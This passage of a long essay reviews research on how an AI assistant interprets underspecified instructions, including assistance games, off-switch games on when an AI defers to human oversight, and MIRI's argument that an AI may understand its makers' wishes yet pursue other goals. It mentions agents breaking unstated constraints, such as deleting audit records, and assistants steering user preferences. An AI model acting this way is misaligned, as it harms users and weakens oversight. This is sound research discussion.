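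Yudkowsky also says that someone with a safe genie shouldn't need to say anything, because the genie would already share the values behind the wish. That could be true if the genie also knew everything about its owner's circumstances, but an assistant who shared all the manager's values would still have to find out which folder she meant.

### Narrow aims and the norms of a role

In *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano distinguishes two kinds of system that learn what someone wants. An ambitious learner infers a person's preferences about the very long term. It could go on pursuing their goals after their death or, if humanity disappeared, even rebuild the kind of civilisation people would want. A narrow learner infers the aims behind what the person is doing now, such as scheduling an appointment for Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone, or fixing a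 bug without introducing new ones. It may correct their mistakes, but only those they would recognise as mistakes.

The ambitious version has to settle questions on which people are unsure or contradict themselves, such as how to weigh their own welfare against other people's. Christiano thinks it is unclear how to do this even with unlimited computing power. The narrow version is more practical, but he worries that it may not be enough in the long run, because people will want machines to make plans that no human would have thought of. He responds that a narrow learner could learn aims such as keeping its user in effective control, and could continue asking questions as circumstances changed.

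*What is narrow value learning?* defines a narrow learner by its domain, as one that produces the behaviour people want in a limited area and is not expected to cope with new circumstances. This definition leaves less room for unstated conditions than Christiano's, whose appointment example already includes a concern for other people's convenience. The simplest method is imitation. A system that had copied a thousand tidy folders might handle the reports folder well until it found something none of them contained, such as a letter from the auditors asking the firm to preserve a particular file.

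For most office work, Christiano's narrow learner would learn enough. It has to learn that the manager wants to get through the audit without trouble, which requires learning why people keep records and what auditors do with them. It doesn't have to judge whether the firm's business is good for the world.

Some of what a narrow learner needs comes from the norms of the role it fills. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should build AI systems to meet the standards appropriate to their social roles, and that everyone with a stake in a role should help negotiate its standards. For a system with one task, these would be the standards of that task. A general-purpose assistant should follow the ideal of a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy one person's preferences or the whole of human morality.

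They also think that current training already does something like this, although developers describe it as learning human preferences. The people who rate a model's answers during training usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, which are standards for a kind of work, rather than report what they personally want. Developers also write such standards down, as Anthropic does in its constitution and OpenAI in its Model Spec.

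Role norms would fill many of the gaps in ordinary instructions. A bookkeeper knows to keep the ledgers and the working papers, and a new employer doesn't have to explain why. In Lieber's example, the customs of service and trade accounted for half the conditions. But to interpret "fair price", the servant has to know what buyers and sellers consider fair. The reader of an instruction also has to work out which role applies. Discarding superseded drafts might be good practice in a design studio but misconduct in an accounts department facing an inquiry.

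The norms of a role settle fewer questions as the role gets broader. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person prefers, or carry preferences from one context to another without good reason. It leaves hard choices to the person, puts their values ahead of a passing request when the two conflict, and considers others who might be harmed. These standards are sensible, but they nearly describe a decent and tactful person, so at this level of generality there is little difference between a role norm and a general value. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim that their list is definitive, and they expect society to decide what the role should require.

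### What a gap-filler may aim at

Using general values to understand a request is different from making those values the goal. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI system could align with: a person's instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they want), informed preferences (what they would want if rational and informed), interests, and values (what the system morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it). These six aims could lead to different actions on the old drafts in the reports folder.

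| Aim | What the assistant might do with the drafts |
|---|---|
| Instructions | Anything that counts as cleaning up, including deleting them all |
| Expressed intentions | What the manager had in mind when she wrote |
| Revealed preferences | Keep them, if she kept her drafts before every earlier audit |
| Informed preferences | Keep them for now, because she would want that if she knew the backup had failed |
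| Interests | Keep copies that would protect her if the auditors had questions, whatever she prefers |
| Values | Keep any draft the auditors are entitled to see, even if she wants it gone |

Gabriel finds a problem with each aim. Following instructions too literally gives people what they asked for rather than what they wanted, as happened to King Midas, and intentions can be misinformed or harmful. Many different sets of preferences could explain the same behaviour, and everyday behaviour reveals little about what someone would want in an emergency. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) adds that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or endorsing the choice. People with full information can still want to harm themselves or others. They also aren't entitled to steal, even when stealing is in their interest. Aiming for values avoids some of these problems, but somebody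 has to decide whose values to use.

A reader trying to recover intended meaning should aim mainly at expressed intentions. But intended meaning also includes conditions the manager would insist on without having thought of them, so the reader has to draw a little on her informed preferences. Just telling her about the backup would probably make her want the files kept. It would be much more presumptuous to infer what she would want after a year of reflecting on why records are kept. Interests and moral values can still limit what an assistant will do, but they don't reveal what the manager meant by her message.

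Even an assistant that aims only to do what people intend may need to know a good deal about values. Gabriel gives two reasons. The implied meaning of words depends on a culture's institutions and practices, and some instructions refer to values directly, such as "do what is best for everyone". General values can therefore be good evidence of what somebody intends, even if they are not the assistant's own goal.

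### Whether language models already know enough

Value misspecification means giving a system an objective that leaves out things people care about. Matthew Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, had made a large part of this problem easier. He was arguing against Yudkowsky and two colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger. Barnett wrote that GPT-4 usually did what he intended rather than what he literally said, and could distinguish good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an average person.

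By his account, the MIRI researchers would reply that he had misunderstood them, that they had never doubted an advanced AI could learn what people value, and that the hard part was getting it to care. Soares had written that such a system could of course read Wikipedia, watch some people and work out what it needed to know about value. In a note added to his essay in May 2024, Yudkowsky said that the burning-building story concerned how much information it takes to describe human values, and hence what people would have to get an AI to want, not what a superintelligence could understand or predict.

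Barnett had anticipated much of this. He argued that MIRI had described two difficulties, specifying what people value and getting a machine to pursue it, and that language models had reduced the first. An AI could understand human values but lie about them or say nothing, whereas people could ask GPT-4 questions and use its answers. He wasn't claiming that MIRI expected AI to be ignorant of human values, or that GPT-4 cared about them. As evidence of MIRI's earlier view, he cited a 2017 talk in which Soares discussed the enchanted broom in *Fantasia* that keeps filling Mickey Mouse's cauldron until the room floods. Soares said that "as fictional depictions of AI go, this is pretty realistic", and explained that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about.

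Barnett seems right about the talk, and his observation about ordinary requests has held up well. A current model asked to fill a cauldron would stop when it was full. MIRI's reply concerns systems that search much harder than an office assistant does, and the Outcome Pump argument still applies to them. A description of human values accurate enough to choose among ordinary plans may fail badly when a system uses it to select the one plan in a billion that scores highest. We can't tell from GPT-4's sensible answers to everyday questions how it would judge such plans.

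A year after his essay, Barnett wrote that he still believed its main argument but had worded it carelessly. He restated it as the behavioural claim that language models usually carry out instructions as their users intend. Much of the argument took place on the forum LessWrong, where readers returned to the essay in a review of 2023 posts. The results appeared in February 2025. One reader thought people had indeed changed their minds, because in 2007 they had believed it impossible to extract even approximate human values safely. Another called the essay extremely important but badly executed, and said the discussion had made almost no progress. Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), arguing that an AI could understand perfectly well what its makers wanted and still pursue something else.

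A less dramatic gap between knowledge and action matters more to someone delegating an errand. A model may answer, when asked, that nobody should destroy audit records, then delete them halfway through a long task because nothing prompted it to apply the rule. Some of the failures in Huang and colleagues' tests, where agents finished tasks but broke unstated constraints, may be oversights of this kind, and others may be due to ignorance. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask the same model, outside the task, whether a careful person would have observed each constraint. If it answers yes for a constraint it broke during the task, it had the knowledge and failed to use it.

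### Whose judgement fills the gap

A reader who fills gaps from general values may do what it thinks best instead of what the speaker wants. Lieber saw a version of this danger in legal "construction", his term for drawing conclusions that go beyond what a text directly expresses. He called it "dangerous, yet indispensable". A judge who goes beyond the words in the name of good sense may be following a private opinion, and the people who wrote the law may never get a chance to object.

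This can happen even if the reader doesn't want to impose anything. Suppose seven managers in ten want a folder of final versions and three want every draft. An assistant that always follows the majority is right 70% of the time, but it fails the same three managers every time. A human assistant with odd assumptions affects one office, but a widely used AI model can make the same wrong guess in thousands. It will most often fail people with unusual wishes, who have the most to lose from being treated as typical.

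Defenders of general values can answer that they treat these values as evidence of what the speaker wants, which better evidence about her can override. If the manager has said that she keeps her drafts, what most managers do no longer matters. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' ideal assistant likewise doesn't presume to know what someone prefers, and Christiano's narrow learner corrects only mistakes that the person would recognise. This suggests that the assistant can test an assumption by asking whether the manager would say "of course" on hearing it. She surely would if the assumption was that the ledgers shouldn't be destroyed, but she might not if it was about the drafts. Reasonable managers differ about drafts, so general values are a poor guide to her wishes there.

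The test works better for conditions that stop the assistant doing something than for those that add to the work. Almost everyone would agree that a request to clean up a folder doesn't permit destroying evidence, but far fewer would agree that it permits reorganising the whole department's filing system, even if that would be an improvement. Leaving things alone isn't always safe, though. If the disk is about to fill up and stop the accounting software, an assistant that deletes nothing out of caution has also made a choice on the manager's behalf.

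The reply can't cover every case in which an assistant acts on general values. If the manager says she wants one draft deleted because it shows that somebody altered the revenue figure, her meaning is clear. An assistant that keeps the file may be right to do so, but it is refusing her instruction and should tell her so, instead of presenting the refusal as a better reading of what she meant.

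## The case for asking

Asking the manager whether she wants her old drafts kept would take a few seconds, and neither the drive nor general values can settle the question. People who favour asking usually see it as more than a useful last resort, because they think speaker and hearer work out what an instruction means together. On this view, a reader who interprets an instruction alone is doing only half the work.

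### How people settle meaning in conversation

Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a real exchange in which a man they call Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car, stumbling just before the last word. She says "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah". In their view, Alan hadn't managed to ask his question until Barbara showed she understood it. They call this process grounding. The speaker presents some words, the hearer gives evidence of having understood them, and the two continue until both believe the hearer has understood well enough for their current purposes.

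The amount of evidence needed depends on what is at stake. People taking down a telephone number want every digit right, and customers repeated the number back more than 70% of the time in one set of British calls to directory enquiries. An assistant should likewise require more evidence before deleting files than before renaming them.

Under Grice's maxims of Quantity and Manner, a speaker should produce a message that is complete, clear and brief. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986), in *Referring as a collaborative process*, proposed instead that speaker and listener minimise their combined work, from the first attempt at a phrase until both accept it. In one experiment, a speaker who had to identify an abstract figure said "the person ice skating that has two arms?", with the rising tone of a question. The speaker could not have worked out in advance whether that description would suit this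 particular partner, so it was quicker to try it.

This changes what the assistant should conclude from a short message. On Grice's account, the manager wrote only "clean up the reports folder" because she thought it was enough. On Clark's, she may have sent it as a first attempt and expected the assistant to ask if it needed more information.

Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) provide the best evidence that people everywhere ask for clarification, in *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*. They filmed families and friends talking informally in 12 languages from 8 language families, including Mandarin, Siwu in Ghana, Murrinh-Patha in northern Australia and Argentine Sign Language. In 48.5 hours of conversation they found 2,053 cases of repair, in which a listener signals a problem with what the speaker just said and the speaker is expected to fix it, or about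 one case every 1.4 minutes. Three types of question alone made up 92% of the cases on average.

| Type of question | Example | For the reports folder | What the speaker usually has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open request | "Huh?" | "Sorry, what do you need?" | Repeat the message |
| Restricted request | "Who?" | "Which reports folder?" | Supply the missing part |
| Restricted offer | "She had a boy?" | "The quarterly accounts?" | Say yes, or correct the guess |

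Dingemanse and colleagues concluded that people choose the most specific question they can. They couldn't observe which questions a listener was able to ask, so they compared how often listeners used open requests in different situations. The estimated chance of an open request was 39% when nothing had interfered with the message, 78% with background noise, and 76% when the listener had been busy with something else. If a first open request failed to solve the problem, the chance that the next would also be open fell to about 17%. Specific questions are longer and take more effort to ask, but they save the other person work. On average, the question and its answer together were about as long as the remark they repaired.

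Many of these repairs fixed problems with hearing what was said, which don't arise in email, and the count leaves out misunderstandings that nobody noticed. Still, one repair every 1.4 minutes seems to conflict with Piantadosi and colleagues' working assumption that miscommunication is rare enough to ignore.

### What inference can't reach

The main argument for asking is that some of what a reader needs exists only in the speaker's head. Bach's argument about context implies that an assistant could notice everything on the drive and still not know what this manager wants done with her drafts.

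Watching her work might seem to solve this, since behaviour is evidence of what people want. Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, prove that there can be a ceiling on what an observer learns this way. Suppose a person has one of two goals and makes a move that would be among the best under either. Let *b* be the observer's prior probability for her actual goal and *b*′ the prior for the other. If *k* moves are equally good under her actual goal and *m* under the other, then even an observer who assumes she is perfectly rational can raise the probability of her actual goal only to

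*mb* / (*mb* + *kb*′)

Suppose the manager starts on the folder herself while the assistant watches, and the assistant thinks there is one chance in four that she wants every draft kept. If she does, her only sensible first step is to label them. If she wants final versions only, she is equally likely to start by labelling or deleting. She labels a draft. The formula gives a probability of 0.5/1.25, or 0.4, that she wants every draft kept, so the assistant still believes she probably wants the drafts gone. If both wishes had allowed the same first steps, it would have learned nothing.

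Lazarski and Fisac illustrate the result with a robot that helps a person build one of two shapes from blocks. If the robot initially assigns a probability of less than one third to the shape she wants, none of her moves can stop it from building the other one. This limit disappears if she chooses her moves to inform the robot and the robot interprets them that way. The robot can then distinguish the goals in a single step, from moves that would look equivalent if she were working alone. A person in an office can simply say what she wants.

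A defender of inference can reply that the ceiling applies to a single step, and that the manager's tenth step might reveal what she wants. That is true if the assistant sees ten steps before it has to act. The argument also doesn't establish how many instructions depend on such facts, and it assumes that she already has a preference about the drafts.

### Assistance games

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a person and a helper as players in a game, now called an assistance game. A human and a robot receive the same payoff, but only the human knows what it depends on, and the robot starts with a probability for each possibility. Both do better when the robot learns what the human wants, so she has a reason to teach and the robot has a reason to learn, without anyone programming either aim separately. A robot that silently watches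 someone make coffee efficiently will miss a lot. It would learn more if she showed it where the spare supplies were and it asked what the button with the steam symbol was for.

Their smallest example shows why a person might choose a less valuable action in order to teach the robot. She makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that took this as ordinary behaviour would conclude that she much preferred staples and make 90, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, and the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

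The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the paper, has since built a general proposal for safe AI on this idea. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) restates his three principles. A robot's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, it should start out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them should be human behaviour.

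Asking permission is the simplest case. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, gave a robot three choices: carry out a plan, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to allow or stop it. If *U* is the plan's value to her, and she allows exactly those plans that are good for her, then

E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

The left side is the expected value of announcing the plan, and the right side is the expected value of the better of the other two choices. Announcing is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the plan could be either good or bad for her.

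Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. The assistant thinks the booking's value to its user is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the user will approve six times in ten, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18 on average.

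### What the argument for deferring needs

The inequality holds only if the person is a good judge of the plan. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch. The robot must also be unsure of what the person wants, because if it is certain, it has no reason to defer to someone who might make a mistake. Benavoli and colleagues prove a related result: a robot will remain under an imperfectly rational person's supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her preferences, rather than relying on a single best guess.

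Even small doubts about the user's answers can remove the assistant's reason to ask. Neth changes the hotel example so that the booking's value to the user is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is now worth 40 on average, and asking first is worth 40.5. If the user's answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being the opposite of her real preference, because of a mishearing, a lie or self-deception, the assistant does better on average by booking without asking. That may be sensible when the assistant's starting beliefs are sound. But the appeal of an uncertain assistant was that nobody would have to specify the user's preferences correctly in advance, and specifying the right starting beliefs about them is probably just as hard.

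The original off-switch game also assumes that the human knows what the plan is worth to her. The office manager doesn't, because she hasn't heard that last night's backup failed. If the assistant asks only "May I delete the old files?", she may well say yes, and the question will only have made her responsible for the loss. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber et al. (2025) studied cases in which the human and the AI each have private information. When both played optimally, more communication never lowered their shared expected payoff, but a limited amount could make the AI defer less often.

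Several people may share the folder. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) extended the model to a robot serving people with different interests, and warned that some of them may misrepresent what they want to influence the robot. A finance director and an office manager who disagree about drafts would each have a reason to exaggerate.

Researchers also have to list the goals a person might have. According to *AssistanceZero* (2025), most earlier studies allowed about ten or fewer, in small grid worlds with aims such as collecting lemons, whereas its own environment allows about 10⁴⁰⁰. Scale is becoming less of an obstacle, but it is doubtful how well the theory describes today's AI agents. Neth notes that nothing in the transformer architecture used in language models obviously corresponds to maximising expected utility. Assistance games explain why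 a good helper would have a reason to ask, but researchers still have to test whether a given model does.

### The limits of questions

The assistant has to notice that something is unclear before it can ask a useful question. In *Interview Review*, Spoletini, Ferrari and colleagues tested how well people do this in requirements interviews, where an analyst questions a customer about software the customer wants built. They recruited 42 students, 30 at Kennesaw State in the United States and 12 at the University of Technology Sydney. Half played customers and had a week to think of a phone app that could be built for $30,000. The other half played analysts and had half an hour to interview them.

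Afterwards each analyst listened to a recording of the interview, noting the points they had asked about at the time and the points they now wished they had raised. A student who had played a customer in a different interview listened to the same recording independently. Of all the ambiguities found, the analysts had noticed 32% during the interview. The listeners found the other 68% only on review, including 37% that the student alone identified. Only 5% of the total were ambiguities that both listeners found on review.

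Reviewers were told to stop the recording wherever they would have asked a question, including to get more detail, so these figures don't mean that the analysts misunderstood two thirds of what they heard. Nobody went back to the customers to check whether the extra questions would have produced anything useful. The analysts were also beginners, and training may matter a lot. Ambiguities noticed only during the interview made up 35% of the total at Kennesaw State and 8% in Sydney. Spoletini and colleagues think the Kennesaw State course's greater emphasis on ambiguity may explain the difference.

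The study still counts against relying on asking as you go. People miss things while they are busy following a conversation, and listening again doesn't recover everything a second person would catch. An assistant working from a written message has an advantage because it can reread the message before replying. The reviews took roughly twice as long as the interviews, though, so a second look adds time.

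Asking can also fail because the answer is inadequate. When Lucan asked about the guns at Balaclava, he got only a vague gesture. In requirements interviews, some of what customers know is tacit. They use it without thinking about it or can't put it into words, so a direct question may not bring it out.

People may also not yet know what they like. In simulations, *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) tested a robot helping people who were still learning which options were rewarding. The robot could help, but one that assumed they already knew could leave them worse off than no help. Benavoli and colleagues add that someone forced to choose between options she can't compare may choose differently the next time. The assistant would then mistake an arbitrary answer for a preference.

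A question can even create the preference it was supposed to discover. "Shall I clear out the old drafts?" makes deletion sound normal, and a manager who had never thought about her drafts might agree. The mathematical case for gathering information before acting assumes that gathering it doesn't change the person's preferences. Neth observes that a proposal might change them, and that an assistant could have an incentive to make them easier to satisfy. This worry is theoretical and comes with no measurement of how often it happens.

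### Drafts, assumptions and options

Defenders of asking can answer some of these objections by pointing out that the assistant can ask by presenting a plan. It could send the manager a list of the files it plans to delete and wait for her reply. It doesn't have to know that the file explaining the third-quarter revenue figure is important, because she can spot the name on the list. She may also recognise a mistake that she could never have warned against in advance. Formally, this is the robot's third choice in the off-switch game, which is to announce a plan and wait. It also resembles Dingemanse and colleagues' restricted offer, since the assistant works out the plan and the manager may only need to say yes.

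People check understanding in stages for the same reason. Clark and Brennan quote an expert teaching a novice to assemble a pump, who says "Take the spout", describes it, and waits for an "okay" before explaining where it goes. The assistant could sort the folder first and show the result before deleting anything. The right size for each stage depends on the medium. Brennan notes in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers* that people writing emails and letters tend to check larger portions at a time than people talking, because each exchange takes more effort. One message with a proposed layout and three open points will probably suit the manager better than four separate emails.

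Stating an assumption requires even less effort from her. The assistant might write, "I'm treating anything older than a year as surplus, so tell me if that's wrong." But she may not read it. According to Clark and Brennan, people in conversation look for positive signs of understanding, such as a nod or a relevant reply, and don't settle for the absence of complaint. An unanswered email gives no such sign. Her silence might be enough for moving files into a subfolder, which she can reverse, but it is poor evidence that she agrees to lose them.

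Offering options helps when she would struggle to describe what she wants but would know it when she saw it. Spoletini and colleagues included "Do you mean A or B?" among the question forms they gave their reviewers. This form works badly if the right answer is C or if she has no settled view, so the assistant should make it easy for her to say "neither" or "I don't mind".

Drafts can also influence her, perhaps more than questions do, because accepting a finished layout is easier than thinking of a better one. They also reveal only the choices that the assistant shows her. If it shows her a tidy new folder, she will see the files that are still there, but she needs the list of deletions to notice a missing file.

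## Whether there is a complete intention to recover

All three views treat the manager's meaning as something that exists before the assistant starts work. But she may never have thought about the old drafts, and then it isn't clear what the assistant would be recovering. Ludwig Wittgenstein raised this problem in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In his example, someone tells him to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether that person must have thought of excluding dice when giving the order.

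Wittgenstein evidently thinks not. Elsewhere in the book he imagines asking people who want a broom whether they meant the broomstick and the brush fitted to it. They would probably answer that they hadn't specially thought of either, which he calls the right answer. Just as people can mean a broom without thinking about its parts, it seems they can rule out gambling without thinking about dice.

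### What the speaker would have said

The natural defence of the objection is that the speaker was disposed to say no if asked beforehand whether gambling would do. Wittgenstein accepts something like this for a teacher who tells a pupil to keep adding two and claims to have known all along that 1002 comes after 1000. He takes the teacher to mean roughly "I would have said 1002 if you had asked", and doesn't doubt that this is true. He compares it to saying that you would have jumped in after someone if they had fallen into the water. Anyone who counts unstated conditions as part of an instruction because the speaker would insist on them relies on the same idea.

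This works well for the ledgers, because the manager would give the same answer about destroying them no matter who asked, when they asked, or how they worded the question.

The drafts are harder because she might sincerely say yes both to "Shall I get rid of the superseded versions?" and to "Do you want to be able to show how the figures changed?" The first answer supports deleting the files and the second supports keeping them, and nothing about her that afternoon settles which one shows what she wanted. She might also favour deletion on Monday and then, after an awkward phone call from the auditors, want to keep everything on Tuesday.

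Some changes of answer don't undermine the dispositional account. If she learns that last night's backup failed and decides to keep the files, she is acting on her existing wish not to lose the only copies. When her answer changes only because the question is worded differently, it is much harder to find an existing wish that explains the change.

One repair is to count a condition as settled only if she would give the same answer to every fair version of the question, given the same facts. Her answer about the ledgers passes this test, but her answer about the drafts may not. Accepting this repair means giving up the claim that her intention is complete, because on some points she would have no intention yet.

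Wittgenstein would probably not have minded an incomplete intention. He says that we don't know the boundaries of the word "game" because nobody has drawn any, and that we can draw one for a special purpose. People measured things in paces before anyone defined a pace as 75 cm. He also defends the instruction "Stay roughly here", spoken in a city square with a wave of the hand. That instruction is good enough for somebody waiting for a friend, but not for somebody who has to bolt a bench to the pavement, and people who delegate work often need that greater precision.

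### Meaning no single thing

Intentions can be incomplete in ordinary statements as well as in orders. Buchanan (2024), in *Underspecification and Communication*, restates an argument he first published in 2010. Two students, Chet and Tim, have bought bottled beer for a party and put it on ice in a bucket. Chet says, "Every beer is in the bucket." He might mean every beer they bought, every beer they will serve, or every beer at the apartment. These claims differ, because an old can at the back of the fridge would make the last false but leave the first true.

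Buchanan argues that Chet meant none of them in particular. Peet (2023), in *Collective Communicative Intentions in Context*, spells out the two assumptions behind this. The first is that you can't rationally intend something it would be irrational to expect, and Chet has given Tim no way to pick out one claim from the others. The second is that you can't intend an outcome if you don't care whether it happens, and Chet doesn't care which of these claims Tim arrives at. Tim has still understood him perfectly, so Buchanan concludes that Chet conveyed a range, or "cloud", of claims.

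Hodgson accepts most of this but holds that Chet meant many claims at once. Peet finds that hard to reconcile with Chet's indifference, since Chet would then have partly failed if Tim grasped only one claim, and grasping one is plainly enough. Peet proposes instead that intentions can be partial. Someone with a fallen tree across the driveway may plan to try a crowbar, a chainsaw and a tow rope, unsure that any of them will work and committed to none. Chet could have a partial intention of that kind towards each claim.

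Peet's reply seems the best of these, because it keeps the ordinary idea that people mean definite claims and also covers messages that several people write together. In his example, plane-crash survivors spell out "Everyone is stuck on this island" in rubbish on a beach. They agree on the words without discussing who "everyone" includes. A finance director and an office manager could easily agree on "clean up the reports folder" in the same way. But partial intentions don't give Chet or the survivors a single complete meaning, so even on the most conservative reply, the assistant has no such meaning to find.

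Peet mentions the philosopher Davies's point that all acceptable readings will always share some coarser claim. In Chet's case, that claim is that the beer for the party is in the bucket. An assistant can often begin with the part of the job that every reading shares.

King calls the general phenomenon felicitous underspecification, meaning that a context-sensitive expression works well even though the context gives it no unique value. King (2024), in *Précis of felicitous underspecification*, describes surfing with a friend, Glenn, and seeing some people to the south get incredible rides. He said, "Those guys are good." "Those guys" could have referred to any of several overlapping groups of surfers, and King hadn't settled on one, but Glenn understood the remark without difficulty. King thinks that listeners use the question under discussion to choose among the candidate interpretations.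 Sometimes they accept all of them, sometimes they accept only that at least one is true, and sometimes the choice makes no difference.

The strongest reply is that many such remarks have a single, indefinite meaning. Roberts (2024), in *Anaphora resolution vs. supplementation*, discusses King's example of Jamie, who had a month's vacation in May, July or September, though nobody remembers which. A friend says, "Jamie went to Costa Rica." King counts three candidate times, but on Roberts's analysis the sentence just places the trip during that vacation, whenever it was. Similarly, someone can say that a raccoon got into the garbage and that "it made a mess" without knowing which of the four local raccoons did it. Speaks (2024), in *Is there such a thing as felicitous underspecification?*, also looks for ways to explain King's examples without accepting his conclusion, though more to suggest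 options than to refute him.

Roberts's reply would cover many instructions. For example, "Put it in one of the archive folders" has a definite meaning that several actions satisfy. But Roberts deliberately leaves out adjectives such as "tall", and "old" in "delete the old drafts" is one of these. John MacFarlane, whose theory Buchanan discusses, treats vagueness as indecision. People readily call 2 mm of facial hair stubble and 10 mm a beard, but they haven't decided about 5 mm, so there is no hidden cut-off to discover. If the manager is undecided in this way about an eleven-month-old draft, studying her more closely won't reveal whether she counts it as old.

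Chet and King could leave things open because nobody had to act on the difference. Suppose Chet had instead told Tim to put every beer in the bucket, and Tim then found the old can. If Chet doesn't care about the can, Tim follows the instruction whether or not he puts it in. If the can belongs to a housemate who will be annoyed, Chet may start to care as soon as he sees it in the ice. Most of the philosophers' examples involve indifference, which is harmless. The risk in delegated work comes from people who haven't decided yet and will mind later, because their instructions look the same as those of people who don't care.

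### Preferences that form during the choice

Psychologists have good evidence that people often form a preference only when somebody asks for one. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes preferences as often "constructed—not merely revealed" when researchers elicit them. The evidence comes partly from experiments in which researchers ask for the same preference in two ways. For example, a nine in ten chance of £10 and a one in ten chance of £90 are both worth £9 on average, but many people who choose the first bet will put a higher price on a bet like the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic, in their book *The Construction of Preference*, call such results preference reversals. If people were consulting a ranking they already had, choosing and pricing ought to reveal the same one.

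The answer may not last, either. Simon et al. (2008) found that preferences change while people are making a decision, and concluded that people construct them to serve that decision without constraining later ones. If an assistant asks the manager about drafts once and saves "doesn't want old drafts" to a permanent profile, it could be recording a preference she formed only for that decision.

These experiments can't tell us how many of the gaps in a typical instruction are unsettled, because choosing between bets is very different from handing over a task. McKenzie, Sher and colleagues also point out that people in the experiments often judge unfamiliar or even fictitious options. It can then be quite reasonable to look for cues in how the choice is presented. According to Hoeffler and Ariely, in *Constructing Stable Preferences*, most researchers think that people construct preferences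 when a category is new to them and develop more stable ones with experience. A manager may not know what she wants done with drafts at her first audit, but she probably does by her tenth.

Librarians encountered the same difficulty. Robert Taylor's *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (1968) describes four levels of an enquiry. It begins as a dissatisfaction that the person can't put into words, then becomes a conscious but rambling description, and then a formal statement. The librarian hears a fourth version, which the person has adjusted to what they expect the library to have. In the early 1980s, Nicholas Belkin and two colleagues gave a reason why the first level is so hard to express. People look for information because something is missing from their knowledge, and that same gap prevents them from specifying what would fill it. Belkin's group proposed that retrieval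 systems should work from a description of the person's problem instead of requiring a precise request.

Recent logs are consistent with this view but don't prove it. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) examined 203 queries that researchers had reworded after reading an AI system's answer. In 176 cases, the final version contained information missing from the first. Some researchers may have discovered what they wanted by reading the answer, but others may have known all along and not bothered to type it, and the logs would look the same either way.

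In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues came closer to observing the change as it happened. They watched nine practitioners use a tool to set criteria for a language model's outputs and grade those outputs. The practitioners needed criteria to grade, but grading led them to add criteria and redefine the ones they had, which Shankar and colleagues called criteria drift. The sample is small, and the models of 2024 are long out of date. But the finding is about the people doing the grading, who may still need to see some outputs before they know how to judge them, even with a better model.

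Researchers who train AI systems to ask questions often assume away this possibility. Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, start from a complete description of an image, hide some of its details and reward a model for recovering them through questions. They define the user's satisfaction with a result *y* as

U(*y*) = Σ *w*ᵢ χᵢ(*y*) / Σ *w*ᵢ

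Here χᵢ(*y*) is 1 if the result has detail *i* and 0 otherwise, and *w*ᵢ is the importance of that detail. Every detail has its weight before the conversation begins. The simulated user works from that description, so its preferences cannot change during the conversation, and it cannot add new ones.

Pranav M R and colleagues then tested the trained assistant with 76 people in 456 sessions, and it helped them match reference images more closely with fewer questions. This is good evidence that models can learn to ask for what a person already knows. But the reference images fixed the details in advance. Somebody who wants "a nice picture for the hallway" may not care about the colour of the sky until they see a green one.

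### Evident, hidden and unsettled meaning

These findings suggest sorting the unstated parts of an instruction by whether the speaker has settled them and, if so, whether the reader can tell. The part Chet is indifferent about counts as settled, because he would accept any reading in the range.

| State of the meaning | Example from the folder | Inference from the situation | General values | Questions |
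|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled and evident | Work on the quarterly accounts and keep the ledgers | Identifies the folder | Protect the ledgers | Add little |
| Settled but hidden | She always keeps every draft, but nothing on the drive shows it | Gives odds at best | Suggest what most managers want | Usually the best source |
| Not yet settled | She has never thought about drafts | Can only forecast what she will decide | Rule out the worst options | May produce an answer she won't stand by |

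The same file can belong in different rows for different people, and its row can change. For example, a draft that the manager has never considered becomes a settled matter once an auditor asks to see it.

When a person has already settled what she means, a reader's probability P(*m* | *w*, *c*) is an estimate of an existing fact. For example, an assistant might give 0.9 to "she wants the drafts kept", which is already either true or false. If she hasn't decided, the 0.9 is a forecast of her decision, and the assistant's next actions may help make it come true. A researcher who checks the forecast against her eventual decision will then be scoring the assistant partly on its influence over her.

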